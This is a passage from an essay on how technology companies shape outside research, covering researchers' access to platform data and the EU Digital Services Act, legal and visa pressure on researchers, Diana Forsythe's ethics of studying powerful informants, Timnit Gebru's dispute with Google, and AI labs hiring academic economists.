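Court records can fill part of that gap, because a lawsuit may make internal documents public. In May 2025, for example, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on "foreign officials" responsible for censoring Americans. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) quotes the internal memorandum behind the policy, which covered any "foreign nationals" responsible for censorship "or complicit in" it, a much broader group than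 the announcement suggested. Court files allow the same comparison with a company's announcements, though a company can reduce the risk of disclosure by asking the judge to seal documents or by settling before trial.

Leaks can show what a company knew. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* cites internal Meta research in which "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. An outsider would have struggled to make that comparison because it requires knowing both how the teenagers felt and what the service showed them. The comparison doesn't show whether the feed caused the problems, since teenagers with these problems may also look for such content.

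Leaked documents are also selected by someone with a reason to leak them. The simplest way for a company to prevent a leak is not to create the document. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company had deleted and edited evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality devices, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data at all. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right about the lawyers' advice, some evidence was never collected, so neither a court nor a whistleblower could produce it.

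### Data from the company

Some questions require quantitative data. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, as part of a settlement worth billions of dollars. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to independently check whether such measures work. Interviews won't be enough, because people are poor judges of how long they spend on their phones.

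The easiest source is an *API*, or application programming interface, which lets one computer program request data from another in a fixed format. A researcher might request every public post about vaccines in March and receive a file of texts, dates and share counts. Most social media companies gave researchers generous API access in the mid-2010s, then cut it back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

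Twitter, now X, also withdrew its free API for academics in 2023. It told some researchers to delete all the Twitter data they had or pay $42,000 a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking how public posts spread on its services. It offered approved researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but Meta also decides what the library contains.

Even while it lasts, this kind of access gives the company several ways to control research. For example, researchers usually have to delete any post that the company has removed. If 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful and the company takes down 40 of them, a researcher who follows the rule is left with 960 posts, 10 of them hateful, and reports a rate of about 1% instead of 5%. The rule protects people who delete something and don't want strangers to keep copies, but it also hides much of the content that a study of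 harmful posts is looking for.

An API mostly provides data on what people post and share, and much less on what the company's software shows them. That steers research towards users' behaviour and away from the design of the product. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the data are complete, as researchers in Meta's Social Science One programme found when their data turned out to be incomplete.

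### Data without the company

*Scraping* means using a program to copy public web pages. Researchers can do it without the company's permission, and it can capture posts before the company removes them. Companies respond by blocking scrapers and forbidding scraping in their terms of service. Researchers who also depend on a company's API may hesitate to publish scraped data for fear of losing access to it.

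A company can also sue. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organization, used scraped data to argue that hate speech on Twitter had increased after Elon Musk bought the company. X sued, alleging among other things that the center had broken its terms of service and cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the center for what it had published, and X appealed. The dismissal is more reassuring for critics than for researchers in general, because it was based on X's attempt to recover money for the effects of a publication and didn't establish a right to scrape.

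In an *audit*, researchers test a system from outside by choosing the inputs and recording the outputs, as Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya did with photographs of faces. To audit a video feed, they might open two accounts that are identical except for the stated age and compare what each receives. If the feeds differ reliably, the stated age caused the difference, a stronger conclusion than most scraped data will support. As with Google's image labels, researchers outside the company can't see why the system behaves this way, and accounts run by a script may not behave like real teenagers. The company can also delete the accounts, since most services forbid fake ones, or change the product and make the result out of date.

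In *data donation*, users give researchers a copy of their own data. They can request it from the company, as European privacy law entitles them to, or install software that records what appears on their screens. This method comes closest to showing what people actually see, but the volunteers are not typical users. People who join a study of political advertising, for example, probably care more about politics than most people do.

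New York University's Ad Observatory used a browser extension to collect the political advertisements that volunteers saw on Facebook. In 2020 Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and in 2021 it disabled their accounts. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* incorrectly says that Facebook sued. Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who hadn't agreed to take part, and that its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission obliged it to act. A Commission official publicly rejected the second argument. Although the volunteers had consented, Facebook could still damage the study by disabling the researchers' accounts.

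### Subpoenas and visas

The dispute led researchers to form the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022. It has about 500 individual and organizational members in 47 countries, and much of its recent work has been about governments.

In 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony. The subcommittee's theory was that the research was a form of censorship. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the Observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down under pressure from the inquiry, the demands for documents and private lawsuits. A subpoena can do this without any finding of wrongdoing, because a small organization may spend much of its money and time answering it. Companies that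 are already in court can use subpoenas too. The coalition says that large AI developers now send aggressive ones to small non-profits, though its announcement doesn't name the developers or describe the cases.

In December 2025 the State Department told consular officers to search the careers of H-1B visa applicants for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. Officers were to try to find applicants with such experience ineligible. Technology companies often use these visas to hire foreign staff. On 23 December the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, barred five people from the country. One was Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who was living in the United States as a permanent resident and obtained a court order against his detention. Another was Clare Melford, whose organization had rated news sites for the risk of disinformation.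 Two ran a German charity that helps targets of online abuse, and the fifth, Thierry Breton, was a former European commissioner.

Rubio's stated reason was that the five had led organized efforts to coerce American companies into suppressing viewpoints they opposed. The claim of coercion has some basis, since Breton had threatened X with penalties under European law and Ahmed's center campaigned for advertisers and platforms to act on its findings. But those actions don't explain why a fact-checker or a compliance officer should lose a visa.

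The coalition sued, and on 14 July 2026 the court suspended the policy while the case continues. It found that the policy probably burdened protected speech because of the viewpoint expressed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Press Statements*, one of the coalition's lawyers called the ruling a major victory but added that the case was not over.

According to the coalition, some members who aren't US citizens had by then narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave the US, and it had suspended its own events there. As the plaintiff, the coalition had reason to stress the harm. But cancelled events and a second summit abroad cost money, so it's unlikely that the coalition claimed this fear only to help its case.

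### What the coalition's survey can tell us

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research also produced the best-known figures on how often researchers meet such obstacles. Its *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, published in October 2026, reported that 72% of the independent AI researchers surveyed called lack of transparency from AI developers a major barrier to their work. Of all the researchers surveyed, 55% said the environment for their personal safety was getting worse.

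The announcement doesn't give the sample size. If 25 AI researchers answered, 72% is 18 people, and with sampling error alone, the true figure for the group could be from about 54% to 90%. With 250 answers, the range would be about 66% to 78%.

Even a larger sample wouldn't make the figures representative, because the coalition surveyed its own members. The coalition exists to resist interference with research, and it describes its members as people who take no money from large technology companies. Researchers with good data-sharing agreements have less reason to join. Members who had met trouble may also have been more likely to respond. The survey is therefore decent evidence that a group of critical researchers finds AI companies opaque, but weak evidence about technology researchers in general.

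It doesn't show a trend either. The coalition's previous survey, summarized in *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, found that 60% faced barriers to data and nearly 70% reported threats to their safety or security. The difference between that 70% and the later 55% doesn't show that safety improved, because the first figure counts people who reported threats and the second counts people who think things are getting worse. Someone who received threats at the same rate in both years would be in the first group but not the second.

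### Why companies restrict access

The best reason companies give for restricting access is privacy. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected the data. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz that harvested information about the people who took it and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all, and he passed the data to a political consultancy. A company that let this happen again would deserve the blame, and researchers' assurances that they can be trusted are not much of a safeguard.

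Security is also a reasonable concern, since a precise description of how a service detects spam is useful to spammers. Trade-secret claims are harder for outsiders to judge, but they aren't always a pretext. Drug-trial companies asked Fisher whether her fieldwork would expose their clients' proprietary information, and she could reassure them because she didn't need that information. Monahan and Fisher point out that an organization may have valid reasons to avoid scrutiny even if nobody there is doing anything wrong.

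The companies' own conduct weakens some of this. Facebook restricted researchers' data on privacy grounds while giving private companies less restricted data for free. Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, observed in a September 2026 lecture that platforms which call their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell it to customers (lecture notes in Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The same objection applies to X's notices. If researchers could have kept the data by paying $42,000 a month, privacy can't have been the main obstacle. X might reply that its data are valuable and that it's entitled to charge for them. That would be an honest commercial reason, but it wouldn't give us reason to think the public is safer without the research.

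Privacy is a strong reason to withhold private messages and records of what a named person watched, but a weak reason to withhold political advertisements or a head of state's posts. Security is a better reason to withhold a spam filter's settings than a count of the posts it removed. A company that refuses every request for the same reason is probably using its best argument to withhold data to which that argument doesn't apply.

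The way a service ranks posts may be both a valuable trade secret and what the public most needs to understand. One compromise is to let a few approved people examine the confidential material under strict conditions and publish their conclusions.

### A legal right to data in Europe

The European Union has adopted this compromise in its Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on services that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use every month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, as a search engine, because it now searches the web. A newly listed service has four months to comply, so OpenAI's duty to give researchers access begins in December 2026. Other AI developers have no such duty unless they also run a listed service, because the Act has no category for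 large AI systems.

Article 40 of the Act contains two rights of access. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can already see on the service, and researchers apply for it directly to the company. Paragraph 4 covers data that isn't public, such as records of what a recommendation system showed its users. Here a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, stands between the researcher and the company. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) sets out the procedure. Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish regulator, and it handles most cases because most of the companies have their European base in Ireland. The steps are:

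1. The researcher applies through an EU website, describing the project and the data it needs.
2. The coordinator in the company's home country decides whether the researcher meets the conditions. The researcher's own national coordinator can help to prepare and check the application.
3. If the answer is yes, the coordinator grants the status of "vetted researcher" and sends the company a reasoned request for the data.
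4. The company supplies the data or asks the coordinator to amend the request. It may do so if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets.

Applicants for data access must belong to a research organization, be free of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. They may study only systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, they must also commit to publishing the results free of charge. They don't have to live in the EU. A study that compares several platforms needs a separate application for each one. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings the coordinators together, says the aim is to balance research with users' privacy and businesses' legitimate interests.

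The coordinators began assessing applications when the detailed rules took effect in October 2025. By 19 May 2026 they had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September Weller reported that they had approved none. Although the companies had lobbied hard against the rules, the delay up to then was mostly in the vetting, because a company has nothing to refuse until a coordinator sends it a request. Regulators who question each applicant over several rounds may be taking sensible care with a new procedure, but a doctoral student with three years of funding still loses time.

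Researchers have been using the right to public data for longer, and companies have been the main difficulty. Weller said that companies disagree about what counts as public, run very different application procedures and don't always answer. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X about $140 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules, including its duties to researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). The law has therefore led X, which was charging researchers half a million dollars a year, to plan changes, though only after a large fine. Researchers don't yet know how good the access will be.

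Much will depend on how "data" is interpreted, because the Act doesn't define it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to narrow the term to ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Those might be enough for someone who counts posts, but they are of little use to someone who wants to study how a company reached a decision.

Researchers have asked for the results of companies' own experiments, which would be more useful. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a feature to different users and compares what they do. Suppose a test found that a calmer feed reduced both bullying and the time people spent on the service, and the company kept the old feed. The results would show what the managers knew when they made that choice. But researchers can request only tests they have some reason to think exist, and Weller found the data catalogues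 that companies must publish highly superficial.

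## What happens when researchers and the people they study overlap?

An employee of a social media company may already know which experiments it ran and how they turned out, while an outside applicant has to guess. But the employee depends on the company for a salary and usually needs its permission to publish. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe was in a similar position for about a decade, as a paid researcher in laboratories that built artificial intelligence and medical software, where she studied the people she worked with. She discussed the consequences for research in fields where science and engineering are hard to separate in "Ethics and Politics of Studying Up in Technoscience", a chapter of *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection of her work published after her death in 1997.

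### One person, several roles

Anthropologists traditionally did fieldwork far from home and wrote it up at a university. Their informants, the people who explained local life to them, had little influence over what happened next. In a laboratory that employs the anthropologist, one person can have several kinds of influence at once. Suppose the head of a lab that makes software for patients hires an anthropologist to find out what patients want to know. The lab head may be:

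- an *informant*, who explains how the team works and can stop explaining
- a *colleague*, who shares credit for the software and expects help in making it succeed
- an *employer*, who decides whether to renew the anthropologist's contract
- a *funder*, who decides whether the next grant application includes money for an anthropologist
- a *reviewer*, whom a journal asks to assess the anthropologist's article because few other people know the field

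These powers can affect what gets published even if the lab head doesn't abuse them. An anthropologist who expects to need another contract soon may cut a harsh paragraph from an article without being asked. A lab head who sincerely thinks the article is wrong may recommend that the journal reject it, and so protect the lab without meaning to.

Forsythe was tied to computing by family as well as pay. It was her parents' field, and she wrote another essay in the collection about doing fieldwork there. *The Autonomy Question and the Changing Conditions of Social Scientific Work* (Hess, 1999) treats her career as typical of a wider change. In her first fieldwork, in Scotland, she had some of the ethnographer's traditional autonomy, which she later lost. Nader had suspected that fieldwork depended on the anthropologist having more power than the people studied. In Forsythe's jobs, the people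 she studied had more power than she did, and her essay describes four dilemmas that came with this.

### Informants who answer back

Forsythe's informants could read what she wrote about them and dispute it in the same journals and meetings. This partly helps, because people who build software will notice when an anthropologist has misunderstood it. But an objection to a fact can sound like an objection to an interpretation. Suppose an ethnographer writes that a team rarely consulted patients, based on notes that record two telephone calls in six months. An engineer who remembers a third call is correcting a fact, while one who says that two calls were plenty is disagreeing with her about what consultation requires, and she has no duty to accept his view. If that engineer also signs her contract, she may find it hard to separate the two kinds of objection.

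Caitlin Petre and Chartbeat drew a similar line, agreeing that the company could review quotations and anecdotes but not her analysis. This limit was probably easier to maintain because Petre wasn't on Chartbeat's payroll. Fellow scholars also responded to Forsythe. Her collection reprints a critical response to her work on engineers, followed by her reply, so readers can judge the argument for themselves. Informants' objections are seldom published this way, and printing them beside the disputed passage would be an easy improvement.

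### Competition with informants

Unlike traditional informants, the people Forsythe studied could apply for the same grants as she did and claim to do her job. One of her essays is subtitled "Medical Informatics Appropriates Ethnography" (medical informatics is the field that builds software for health care). Another takes its title from the view that ethnography is "just a matter of common sense". If a lab's programmers believe that, they can interview a few patients themselves and stop paying for an anthropologist. This gives her a professional reason to argue that their interviews are poor, and gives them a reason to argue that hers are unnecessary.

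A reader should therefore discount each side's opinion of the other a little. Comparing results would be better, for instance by asking whether patients found the software more useful when a trained ethnographer had done the interviews.

### Who owns the notes?

Forsythe asked who owns the field notes of an anthropologist employed by a lab. Anthropologists usually treat their notes as private because they contain things people said in confidence, but an employer may regard them as project data that belongs to the lab like any other product of paid work.

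Whether a researcher can keep a promise of confidentiality depends on who controls her notes. If a junior programmer tells an anthropologist that the lab head ignores bad test results, she can offer him confidentiality only if the lab head has no right to read her notebook. A researcher who leaves the job may also lose the evidence for work she hasn't yet published. Of the four dilemmas, this is the easiest to reduce in advance, because a contract can specify who keeps the notes, who may read them and what happens to them when the job ends. But a researcher who needs the job may not feel able to ask for that clause.

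### What critics owe the people they criticize

Forsythe believed that she owed her informants respect even when she criticized them, though they were often more powerful than she was. They had let her in, worked alongside her and helped to pay her. She also owed her readers an honest account. Respect in this sense requires a critic to present people's reasons as those people would recognize them, but not to approve of them. An ethnographer who thinks that programmers ignore patients should also report that the programmers had a deadline, or believed that doctors could speak for patients.

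Daniel Souleles, who studied private equity firms, sees the obligation differently and argues in *How to Think About People Who Don't Want to Be Studied* (2021) that some of anthropology's ethical norms exist to protect the weak and don't suit research on the powerful. A rule that lets people turn an anthropologist away protects a villager, but it also lets a private equity firm decide whether anyone examines how it treats the companies it buys.

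Forsythe and Souleles disagree less than they seem to, because Forsythe was mostly concerned with how to treat people she knew, and Souleles with whether an institution can refuse scrutiny. Wedel and Kideckel (1994) studied Western aid to Eastern Europe, interviewing both the officials who gave money and the people who were supposed to benefit. In the *Anthropology Newsletter*, they proposed a rule that fits both concerns: researchers' main duty is to individual informants, and they owe much less to the agency that employs those informants. An agency has lawyers and publicity staff, and Wedel and Kideckel thought the idea of a lone anthropologist defending it was ludicrous.

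Their rule is good but incomplete. Individual informants inside an institution differ greatly in power, and they can include its chief executive. Someone also has to decide who counts as powerful, and researchers have an interest in applying that label to anyone they want to expose. A better test is how much control a person has over the matter under study and how badly publication could hurt them. For example, a vice president who ordered a change to a news feed has a weak claim to protection when researchers write about that change, but a strong one when they write about his divorce.

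### Consent, anonymity and leaks

*Consent* normally means that a researcher explains the project and each person may refuse to take part. For private interviews this should apply to everyone, including executives, because someone deceived into an interview has no chance to decide what to say. Souleles's argument is strongest on the limits of refusal. An executive may decline an interview but has no right to stop a researcher from reading court files or interviewing former staff. Forsythe's experience is a warning about permission from the top. If the head of a lab agrees to the fieldwork, the junior staff can hardly refuse, so the researcher has to ask them separately and make it easy for them to say no without the boss finding out.

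Anonymity works badly in small groups. A false name hides a programmer from strangers but not from her colleagues, who will know who complained about the test results and can make her life difficult. The ethnographer may have to alter details, combine several people's remarks or leave out a good quotation. For senior people, anonymity can hide too much, such as who made a public decision. Wedel and Kideckel recommend agreeing at the start of the interview on the terms journalists use. Information "on the record" can appear with the speaker's name, and information "on background" without it. By their definition, the researcher never attributes "off the record" information to anyone, but uses it to understand the subject and to find others who will confirm it openly. An executive can choose among these terms knowledgeably, but a new employee may need them explained.

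*Leaked material* arrives without the institution's consent and often without the consent of the people it names. By Souleles's reasoning, a company's objection isn't enough to keep a researcher from using the material, but the duty of respect still affects how they use it. Meta's internal comparison of what different groups of teenagers saw in their feeds, for example, is useful without the names of the staff who made it. A researcher should also ask the company for any missing context. The leaker is usually the person in most danger, and may be identifiable from a file's format or from who received it. Publishing a whole document lets readers check the interpretation but can expose the leaker, so a careful summary is sometimes better, even though readers must take more on trust.

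### What insiders can see

Researchers inside AI companies have Forsythe's problems on a larger scale, and they are paid much more. They also have direct access to the newest models and the systems for running them, which outsiders can't easily get. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* argues that many kinds of safety research benefit massively from this access. Ideally, researchers would test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and whether the company's precautions prevent it, before the model is released. Outsiders who test it afterwards can document a danger, but too late to stop the launch.

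Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who chose not to work at AI companies, may have given the best account of the advantage insiders have. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (September 2026), they wrote that staff at the leading companies use models months ahead of those available to the public. They call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower" and warn that as professors and students join it, society may lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the companies build.

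Their facts also support the opposite decision. If outsiders are months behind, an expert who stays at a university will be advising the government with old information, and might do more good inside the company. The choice depends on whether the expert can publish what they learn there, which would add to what legislators know. Otherwise, the expert helps the company and leaves one fewer outsider to check its claims.

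The extent of the advantage also depends on the subject. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026, had pushed it to share data on how people use ChatGPT. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, for the *Washington Post*, Tiku (2026) reports that Mishkin had to tell policymakers at a summit in India that these data gave them only a partial picture. A worker's conversations with a chatbot don't reveal whether his employer is about to replace him with software, so the AI company may not know this, though the employer does.

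### The paper Google wanted withdrawn

The best-known dispute over what insiders may publish involved Timnit Gebru, who had tested commercial face-analysis software with Joy Buolamwini. In 2020, while co-leading Google's Ethical AI team, Gebru and colleagues inside and outside the company wrote a survey of known problems with large language models, the kind of software behind today's chatbots. The survey discussed the energy needed to train these models and the difficulty of documenting bias in their enormous training data. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

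Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, knew about the project early on. According to *Wired* reporting quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, Dean gave Gebru a glowing annual review that October and suggested she work with other teams to make language software consistent with Google's principles. Gebru mentioned the paper in her reply. An academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

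In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive under Dean, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager a document listing the paper's faults, with instructions to read it aloud and not send it. By Gebru's recollection and notes, it included complaints that the paper was too bleak and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls. Gebru sent back six pages asking how to revise the paper.

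Gebru then offered Kacholia a deal. Gebru's name would come off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise, Gebru would leave after taking time to settle the team. The same day, Gebru wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of silencing marginalized people and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. Kacholia rejected the deal the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the tone of the second email.

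Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the mailing-list email and a message that Dean sent to staff afterwards. Together with Gebru's public statements, they give the two accounts:

| Question | Google's account | Gebru's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors follow the review process? | They shared the paper one day before the deadline, though Google requires two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for comments. | Gebru told the publicity and policy staff before writing it and sent it to more than 30 researchers. In two months those staff only asked for updates. |
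| What was wrong with the paper? | It ignored later research on making models more efficient and less biased. | Managers wouldn't say who had objected, and ignored a detailed response. |
| How did the job end? | Gebru resigned by setting conditions that Google refused. | Google fired Gebru, who had asked to discuss a leaving date after a holiday. |

Both accounts of the process could be true, because telling the policy staff about a project isn't the same as giving reviewers two weeks with the finished text. Each side leaves something out about how the job ended. Gebru did threaten to leave, and MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she asked to negotiate a last date. But she offered to leave later and lost access to her email before she returned from holiday, so she didn't resign in the ordinary sense.

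The reason for the order matters more, and Google's account of it is weaker. A survey that overlooks recent work can be fixed by adding references, and Gebru had asked what to change. Google's alternative, removing its employees' names, would have left all the omissions in the published paper. That suggests the company mainly cared about what appeared under its name. A company is entitled to care about that, but it isn't a scholarly standard. Academic reviewers are often anonymous too, but authors normally get the reviewers' comments in writing and can submit a rejected paper to another journal. The conference accepted Gebru's paper, which appeared in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

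Dean could point to evidence that Google didn't suppress criticism in general. The company had approved dozens of papers by members of the group, and in Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* (2020) Dean cited its "strong track record of publishing work that challenges the status quo." Others in the field had envied the team's freedom to publish such work. One plausible reading is that Google tolerated criticism until it concerned a technology central to the company's business. A single case can't establish this. Doing so would require a list of the papers Google blocked and a count of how many praised its products.

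The case also doesn't show that Google ended Gebru's employment because of the paper. Fortune (2020) reported Gebru's statement that the dismissal followed the mailing-list email, which Kacholia's message also cited. But the order to retract the paper came earlier, so it is evidence of interference with research whatever caused the dismissal.

### What leaving costs

Forsythe's question about ownership came up again within weeks. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, had kept notes in a company email account on incidents she considered discriminatory. According to Simonite's sources, she wrote a script to retrieve them. Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had removed confidential business documents and broken its security policies. The same files may have been both her notes and confidential documents. It is reasonable for a company to stop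 staff from copying documents in bulk, and for an employee who thinks her employer has wronged a colleague to want the evidence. Because the notes were in Google's system, Google controlled access to them. Gebru had also lost access to her company email account, and Platformer had to get her message from someone else.

Outsiders then protested through peer review, a role Google couldn't take from them. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported that some academics were refusing to review papers by Google's researchers until the company changed its position. Conferences depend on volunteer reviewers, and Google was by one count the world's largest contributor to AI conferences, so a widespread refusal could have hurt the company. But much of the harm would have fallen on junior authors who had no say in what happened to Gebru.

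Gebru later founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), Gebru said the first change should be to separate researchers' incentives from corporations and the military, with funding from elsewhere. Few people who leave a company can start an institute, and Gebru's reputation before the dispute must have helped.

Others leave by choice and differ in how much they say about their employer. CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* describes two departures in February 2026. A researcher named Hitzig publicly criticized OpenAI when leaving the company. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" but said little about Anthropic and didn't explain the decision to leave. A general warning, unlike a specific complaint, gives outsiders nothing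 to investigate, and readers can't tell whether its author was being discreet, was under some obligation or had no particular complaint about the employer.

Moving back to a university also means giving up pay. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, people who moved permanently from academia to industry gained 63% in earnings relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Between 2001 and 2019, pay at the top of industry more than tripled, to $1.94 million a year, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

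After moving to industry, the same researchers published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained far more patents. Such a move usually takes work out of public view, though not necessarily because companies suppress it. Companies mostly pay people to build products, and some of the researchers may have moved because they were tired of publishing. The sample also consists of AI researchers in general, few of whom study companies.

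### Economists on leave

AI companies hire people who study AI's effects on society. Between May and July 2026, Google hired the economist Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired the economists Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. All three work on AI and jobs, and Tiku reports that they will help produce research for decision-makers in government and business.

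All three are on leave from their universities, so they have overlapping roles, as Forsythe did, though in a new form. Jones is a Stanford professor, an Anthropic employee and a member of a Federal Reserve task force on AI. Anthropic says he serves on the task force as an independent expert. Jones may well give the same advice there as before, but the public can't easily tell which role he is speaking in, and his title of professor gives the company some of a university's authority.

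Leave is supposed to be temporary, and ideally a professor returns with knowledge that students and colleagues couldn't get otherwise. But Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to Zhang Yaqi's summary on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn of a report in The Information. He reportedly thinks it is hard to give up the companies' computing power and go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, has also said that she worries about losing faculty to the companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

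Money explains part of the attraction. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one AI researcher. An economist is unlikely to receive anything like that, but people who hope for a job can adjust their work before any company pays them. A list of employers and funders would not show this influence. Stephen Casper, now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former MIT office had considered a future at Anthropic. Casper has declared publicly that he will never work for a large technology company. His remark is an impression of one office floor, and it doesn't show that anyone there avoided a subject.

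The companies reply that the public needs the research. Google's spokesperson told Tiku that decision-makers need more data to respond to what is happening. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, said its work helps produce better data for the world even when the findings are negative for AI. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization concerned with AI's effects on workers, expects the new hires to push for more data to become public. Kinder thinks it would be a loss if they couldn't speak freely, because few experts both know the technology well and have the public's trust.

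Some evidence suggests that company economists can warn publicly about AI. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement, "We Must Act Now", acknowledging how little the profession knew about what AI would do. Korinek, one of its organizers, told Lichtenberg (2026) of *Fortune*, "We are driving in the fog." A company that wanted only reassuring economics would be unlikely to welcome those signatures. But the statement was a general warning that did not name a product or blame an employer, so it is weak evidence that a signatory could publish a finding that hurt sales.

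Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry wouldn't let them publish. He compared the companies to Exxon, which wouldn't let its staff write whatever they wanted about climate change. Carson now chairs a political campaign group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, so he is unlikely to be motivated by hostility to the industry. But he didn't name the firms, and without the papers nobody can tell whether the employers were hiding bad news, protecting trade secrets or rejecting poor work.

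The insiders' case would be much stronger if a company promised in advance to publish certain results whatever they were. One of its economists could announce in January that a report on job losses would appear in June, with the method already fixed. If June passed without a report, outsiders would at least know what was missing.

### The keynote at CSCW

Companies can also influence researchers who never work for them, by telling them which questions will matter. Many regulars at CSCW, an academic conference on how people work and communicate through computers, study technology critically. Its keynote speaker in October 2026 was Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Industrial Illusions* (Prochaska, 2026) gives an attendee's account of the talk. Morris asked the audience to raise their hands by type of employer. Almost everyone worked at a university, and she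 remarked on how few came from industry. She then argued that the field should adapt to a future led by the big AI laboratories or be left behind.

Morris had said that the talk would be provocative, and Prochaska thought many of the topics she suggested were worth studying, including people's relationships with AI and AI systems that direct humans to do physical tasks. But Prochaska objected to the implied threat that scholars who don't follow the companies' agenda will stop being relevant. Morris has belonged to the CSCW community for decades, and the same advice from a university colleague might have passed as an opinion about the field. But she was a DeepMind researcher, and DeepMind was one of the conference's sponsors, so the advice sounded to Prochaska like a message from the industry.

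Morris has a good argument, since more than a billion people use AI and it would be odd for a field that studies people and computers to ignore that. Prochaska answers partly by appealing to researchers' self-interest, noting that the companies now offer them few jobs and little money in return. Microsoft Research, for example, was closing its Social Media Collective, a well-known group of social scientists. This is a fair reply to anyone who recommends following industry for career reasons, but it doesn't answer the argument that AI is important.

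Prochaska also compared CSCW with CHI, a larger conference in the same area with more industry sponsors. He used an AI tool to sort papers by their titles and abstracts, and warned that the results were very rough:

| | CHI 2023 | CHI 2026 | CSCW 2023 | CSCW 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers focused on AI | 19% | 42% | 19% | 31% |
| Share of those that are critical | 7% | 13% | 24% | 24% |

Prochaska concludes that industry's influence lies less in the amount of AI research than in how much of it is positive or neutral. The figures don't support this very well. Multiplying the two rows shows that critical AI papers grew from about 1.3% to about 5.5% of all CHI papers, roughly a fourfold increase, while the share of other AI papers only doubled. CHI was less critical than CSCW in both years, but the gap narrowed as AI took up more of the programme. Sponsors might prefer the conference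 with fewer critics, or the two conferences might attract different kinds of researcher.

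## How much research on technology has ties to the industry?

Sponsorship is the easiest tie to see, because the company's logo is on the conference website. Grants, past jobs and joint papers are harder to find. Two teams have searched for them person by person, one for computer science professors and the other for papers about social media. Both found that ties to companies are common. The percentages depend heavily on what each team counted, and people who repeat them usually omit this.

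### Professors at four universities

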